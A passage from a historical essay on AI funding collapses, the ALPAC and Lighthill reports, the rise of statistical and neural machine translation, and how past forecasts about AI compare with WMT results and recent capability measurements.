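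The money came back because the British government feared falling behind Japan, not because experts had reached a new verdict on Lighthill's arguments. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, which relied heavily on logic programming. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh connects Alvey and similar programmes with a widespread belief that leadership in computing would soon matter more to a country than traditional manufacturing.

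### Three later collapses

In 1969, Pierce returned to the subject of machines and language in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* about speech recognition. According to Furui's summary in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), Pierce argued that people hear very little of what others say and fill in most of it from memory, so a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. ALPAC had relied on a similar assumption about translation. Pierce also called speech recognition research deceptive and a waste of money.

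Furui writes that this judgement led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research until Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it several years later. Nobody had commissioned the letter, but Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell and could act on his own opinion. Research continued elsewhere, and in 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a five-year programme on understanding speech.

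ARPA's retreat from open-ended AI research in the mid-1970s had a different cause. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that American AI had grown largely on public money, and that most of the federal share came from ARPA and other defence units. ARPA had given large sums to a few well-connected laboratories without formal competition or specific demands. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress prohibited the agency from funding research that did not directly serve military needs, because it feared that the military had gained too much influence over universities. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants. The new law is enough to explain the change, though some writers think Lighthill's report also made American funders more sceptical.

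The collapse of the late 1980s hit companies as well as universities. Expert systems had attracted private investors because they were supposed to replace scarce specialists. The best-known, XCON, began with 480 rules and configured orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Haigh explains that other companies also had to hire new experts to maintain software meant to automate expertise, and few could afford it.

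The makers of Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the main AI programming language, lost their market as ordinary workstations became fast enough to do the same job. DARPA had returned to AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing Initiative, but it abandoned the flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. It then moved its computing money towards high-speed numerical work. Disappointing results and the Reagan administration's budget cuts both contributed.

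None of these three collapses, the largest of which came in the late 1980s, followed a commissioned expert report like ALPAC's or Lighthill's.

### Haigh's case against a winter in the 1970s

Haigh argues that the AI community grew steadily through the years usually called the first AI winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by roughly 19 percent a year before the report and 23 percent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

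He adds that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in Google's digitised books during the 1970s. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

These figures make it hard to believe that interest in AI collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence about funding. Joining SIGART cost a programmer little, whereas a laboratory needed a large computer and a paid staff. By Haigh's own account, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. If those laboratories lost much of that support, total research funding could have fallen while membership rose. ARPA did stop funding the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, for example.

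Haigh accepts that the famous laboratories may have suffered. TWiT's summary of his interview on its podcast *Intelligent Machines* describes a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. He thinks the idea of a general cut came from researchers at such places, who were also the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote speeches. This is a good explanation of how later accounts could present a local cut as a worldwide winter. For the 1970s, the evidence supports a fall in funding at some leading laboratories but not a general loss of confidence.

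The later collapse meets Haigh's test much more easily. Mentions of AI in books fell to less than a third of their peak by 2010, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. But AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline was not worldwide.

### When companies pay

Today's warnings of another AI winter concern an industry that gets most of its money from companies rather than governments. Haigh gives three reasons why AI used to depend heavily on a few government agencies: a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, they needed very expensive computers, and they had few products that could attract other sponsors. The third reason largely no longer applies, because AI companies now have products and paying customers. The first two still apply to the most advanced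 models, which a small number of companies build at enormous cost.

A critical report to a government today would therefore threaten AI research less directly than the ALPAC and Lighthill reports did. The government could still restrict AI or stop buying it, but it could not end most of the research by withholding grants. Investors and customers could do far more damage, as they did to the expert-systems companies, without agreeing on a reason or publishing one. Private funding can also depend on very few people. At Bell Laboratories, one senior executive's opinion was enough to stop speech recognition research for several years.

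## How the forecasts held up, in translation and beyond

In its National Academy of Sciences report, ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but put no date on this forecast. Because it concerned what anyone could predict in 1966, later success does not by itself refute it. The committee thought research should continue for the sake of science, as long as nobody justified it by claiming to foresee practical gains. Victor Yngve made bolder forecasts. He expected full automation some day, and predicted that it would be economical if it proved possible, because computers were improving so fast.

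ALPAC was more cautious than the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had argued six years earlier that fully automatic, high-quality translation would never be possible. Bar-Hillel thought that resolving ambiguities often took encyclopedic knowledge of the world, which a computer could never have (Hirst 2013). ALPAC shared his view that machine translation cost too much, but did not claim that fully automatic, high-quality translation would always be impossible. Hirst also notes that David Hays later claimed to have dissented from the committee, although Pierce's covering letter reported agreement.

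Lighthill gave dates for some of his forecasts. He expected AI to split into separate fields over the next 25 years, by 1997, and considered anything after 2000 too uncertain to mention. He also reported a pessimistic view of general-purpose learning programs that extended to the end of the century. He said the 1970s were the wrong decade to start work on teaching programs that conversed with pupils. He was also gloomy about commercially valuable translation, but set no date for it.

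### Translation as a problem of probability

ALPAC's forecast about the quality of machine translation mostly held up for more than twenty years. At the end of the 1980s, Japanese companies were selling about ten translation systems. Their raw output was probably not much better than the output ALPAC had rejected, though Japanese was harder to translate by machine than Russian.

The method that changed this came from IBM. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, treated every English sentence e as a possible translation of a French sentence f, and looked for the most probable one. By Bayes' theorem,

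P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program only had to find the English sentence e that maximised P(e) × P(f|e). The language model, P(e), measures how likely e is as English. The translation model, P(f|e), measures how likely a translator would be to turn e into the French sentence f.

Even a very crude language model can work. One version estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. The researchers shuffled the words in each of 38 short English sentences and had the program find the most probable order. It restored 24 of the sentences exactly.

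The translation model estimated how many French words each English word produces, which words they are, and where they go in the French sentence. In *Jean n'aime personne* ("John loves nobody"), "nobody" produces both *n'* and *personne*. The estimates came from the records of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires to be kept in both languages. IBM had about 100 million words of the English text with the corresponding French, from which it extracted about three million pairs of sentences.

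Nobody had marked which words matched, so the program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. It calculated how probable each matching was, used the results to revise its estimates, and repeated the process. It learned from 40,000 pairs of sentences that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*. It also gave *bravo* a probability of 99 percent as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

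For the translation test, the researchers limited the program to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words and gave it 73 new sentences from the same records. Four translations matched the official English exactly and 31 more were reasonable, for a total of 48 percent. Another 27 were ungrammatical. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, about 60 percent fewer than the 1,916 needed to type the official translations from scratch. Keystrokes are a poor substitute for time, however, and in ALPAC's own trial postediting had taken as long as translating.

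These results were modest and the vocabulary was small, as in the 1954 demonstration. But IBM had not written rules to suit the test sentences, and it had used only about one percent of its paired text to train the translation model. The researchers could hope to improve the program by giving it more text, whereas the Georgetown linguists would have had to write more rules.

The method also bears on Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion. IBM's program could not try every possible English sentence, so it built up partial translations and extended only the most promising. Lighthill had thought that people would have to guide such a search from their own experience. The program instead used text to estimate which translations were promising, although human translators had written that text.

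### Why the committee missed it

Warren Weaver suggested statistical methods in his 1949 memorandum. Brown and colleagues write that researchers soon dropped the idea on theoretical grounds, but that the real obstacles were weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950.

*can be aptly compared with challenges* (Earning My Turns blog, 2008) blames intellectual fashion instead. Statistical translation borrowed its main ideas from communication theory and codebreaking, which should have come naturally to Pierce and the rest of the committee, but they expected progress to come from detailed theories of grammar. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the leader of IBM's statistical work, traces that expectation partly to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In 1957 Chomsky had argued that no statistical model could tell the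 grammatical nonsense "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, since neither had ever occurred in English. Later work showed that some statistical models can tell the two apart, but Chomsky's argument had already discouraged a generation of researchers.

Charles Hockett, the linguist who resigned from ALPAC in 1964, had been interested in a statistical approach. He had encouraged Frederick Jelinek to come to Cornell and help him apply information theory to language, but when Jelinek arrived in 1962, Hockett told him that he had lost interest and was composing operas.

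Both explanations are probably right, but about different things. A committee that believed in statistics could not have produced a useful translator with the computers of 1966, though it might have told the agencies to start collecting translated text. ALPAC had described a system that became more useful as it stored more text, but classed it as an aid to translators. The system, at the European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, printed the stored sentences closest to the one a translator was working on, and each query added to the store.

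Resistance to the statistical approach lasted well into the 1980s. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, the language researcher Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure the approach could not be useful.

### Shared tests as an answer to Pierce

In a 1969 letter on speech recognition, Pierce complained that researchers built elaborate systems and learned nothing certain from them. He wrote that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". Liberman argues that Jelinek's group at IBM got around this objection without waiting for a scientific theory of language. They compared methods on the same training and test material, using a measure of success they had fixed beforehand.

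When Charles Wayne restarted speech recognition funding at DARPA in 1986, he required every group to work on the same task with the same data, and an automatic measure scored them all. At first the main purpose was to convince sceptics that nobody could win money with glamour or deceit. Many researchers complained that the constant testing was like going back to kindergarten. But the method made it easier for newcomers to join and made small gains visible, so DARPA could justify steady funding for decades without a spectacular product. It later extended the method to translation.

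The competitions needed shared data. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium began work in 1992 because researchers lacked data they could share. Liberman founded the consortium, so he has an interest in this account. Faster computers and better methods were also necessary for progress. Still, his explanation of the funding is convincing, because the tests gave officials a series of comparable measurements, which ALPAC had lacked. ALPAC itself had called work on practical tests of translation quality a matter of the greatest importance.

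### From neural networks to general models

Between 2014 and 2017, neural networks replaced IBM's separate models. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list, word by word. Such a system estimates P(e|f) directly by multiplying together the probabilities of each English word, given the French sentence and the English words already written.

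A single list of numbers held too little information about a long sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio addressed this in the same year with "attention", which lets the network weight the French words differently as it writes each English one. Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016 and reported about 60 percent fewer errors than with its previous statistical system. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a design that relied on attention throughout and was faster to train. They tested it on translation, and it later became the basis of general language models such as GPT and Gemini.

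These models now lead at translation. The yearly WMT evaluations, which began in 2006, compare systems on new texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gathered the output of 60 systems and had professional annotators mark the errors for about half of the 30 language pairs. They selected difficult texts where they had enough to choose from. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

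This is strong evidence, but the test differed from ALPAC's problem because it included English into Russian, not Russian into English, and no scientific papers. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard language, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Kocmi and colleagues also found that automatic scores could be misleading. One system had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, yet human judges rated it well below the best.

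The same caution applies to an early ranking from 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to judge translations in 21 language pairs. It ranked GPT 5.5 and other strong general systems near the top and small open models near the bottom. Its developers say such a judge may be too lenient towards translations that closely follow the structure of the original. The competing systems also rely heavily on language models. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which models draft several versions of each passage and then vote between two versions at a time.

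The organisers of WMT26 (2026) planned to have people judge all the systems except broken ones. They planned no human translation for comparison for many language pairs, and for the rest they encouraged translators to postedit machine output. In ALPAC's day, postedited machine output cost the Air Force more than contract translation.

### ALPAC's equation at today's quality

In ALPAC's formula for raw output, the term WN(TM − TH) adds the cost of readers' extra time to the cost of machine translation. If people read machine output as fast as human translation, TM equals TH and the term is zero. At the committee's prices, machine translation then saves $13.97 per 1,000 words, whether one person reads the text or 175 do.

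At ALPAC's prices, with 175 readers, raw machine output saves money if it takes less than about 10 percent longer to read than a human translation. If machine translation were free, that limit would rise only to about 15 percent. More than half of the $7.63 cost, $4.09, was for typing in the Russian, which is unnecessary when the text is already digital, so Yngve was right that the economics would follow.

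The WMT judges marked errors but did not time readers, so equal reading speed is inferred from translation quality. Mistakes may also be harder to notice in fluent text than in a clumsy translation with phrases like "maritime piglets". An agency might still pay someone to check the translation of an important document, and ALPAC's formula for raw output leaves out that cost.

Machine translation became useful to some readers long before its output was good. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering free translations by Systran, a system whose developer had come from the Georgetown project. The translations were rough, but many web users had no alternative. ALPAC had judged usefulness by the needs of American agencies, which had 4,000 contract translators available. Its forecast held for decades for those agencies, but was much less reliable for people without a translator.

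### Lighthill in 1997 and in 2026

| Subject | Lighthill in 1972 | 1997 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Club standard; masters win easily | A machine beats the world champion | Self-taught programs far surpass people |
| Handwriting | Apparently "completely out of reach" | Banks use machines to read amounts on cheques | Routine, with some errors |
| Speech | Only very small vocabularies | Dictation software on sale for home computers | Wide everyday use, with some errors |
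| General learning systems | Not expected before 2001 | None | General language models |
| AI as one field | Will split by 1997 | Largely separate specialisms | Shared methods across most of them |

The first three rows need care because they are Lighthill's descriptions of the state of the art, not predictions. His description of chess even fits IBM's Deep Blue, which won in 1997. Deep Blue searched huge numbers of positions and scored them with a formula that people had designed and tuned, so Lighthill could still have credited people with the intelligence and the computer with the speed. That changed in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules, learned chess by playing against itself and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

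The forecasts to which Lighthill attached dates held up well. No general learning system of the sort he described existed by 2000. AI had partly split by 1997, as he predicted, with researchers in speech, vision and robotics often having their own methods and conferences. DARPA funded speech and translation work under the name "human language technology". But the name AI and the general conferences survived.

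The split has since largely reversed. Lighthill expected success to come from researchers building detailed knowledge of one problem into each program. In 2025 a general model beat systems built specifically for translation, and most of the competing teams had also started from language models. However, brain research has remained a largely separate subject, as he expected.

The optimists missed their deadlines by much more. Lighthill quoted letters from unnamed "able and respected scientists" who thought the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened. General models now have very broad knowledge and outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, so the optimists were more accurate than Lighthill about what machines could eventually do. But their dates would have badly misled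 someone planning research in 1973.

### How the forecasters went wrong

ALPAC and Lighthill both judged a goal by the methods people were then using to reach it. The committee believed that translation had to wait for a theory of language, and Lighthill believed that programs depended on rules of thumb that people supplied. Their criticisms of existing programs were mostly sound, but they mistakenly treated the failure of those programs as evidence about every other approach, including ones that needed far more computing power and text than anyone had at the time.

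Both reports also had too few measurements to show a trend. ALPAC had one careful set of quality ratings and a misleading comparison with 1954. Lighthill looked back over 25 disappointing years and expected robot-building to keep disappointing. Liberman writes that, contrary to what many well-informed people expected, speech recognition and translation became usable through many small improvements over several decades. A report written at one point in that period could hardly have detected such gradual progress.

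Pierce came closest to seeing what was missing when he warned, in the statement that accompanied ALPAC's report, that small-scale experiments and miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive". He said researchers could tackle the real problems only with a large enough grammar, dictionary and body of text. That was a fair criticism of the 1954 demonstration, and it also applied to the hopes people later placed in Winograd's blocks world. But small experiments can mislead pessimists too. IBM's 1990 program produced more ungrammatical sentences than exact matches, and anyone who judged the statistical method by that output alone would have underestimated it.

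Present-day assessments deal with these problems in different ways. Like ALPAC's report, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence for governments, but it treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible before 2030. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the independent evaluator METR, estimated the length of the tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long skilled humans take to do them. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The Safety Report covers a wider range of risks but is harder to prove wrong, whereas later measurements can quickly show whether METR's trend has continued. METR's figures depend on its choice of tasks, however,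 and it has had to add harder ones as models improve. It therefore has to keep its old and new tasks on a common scale, which ALPAC did not do in its comparison with 1954.
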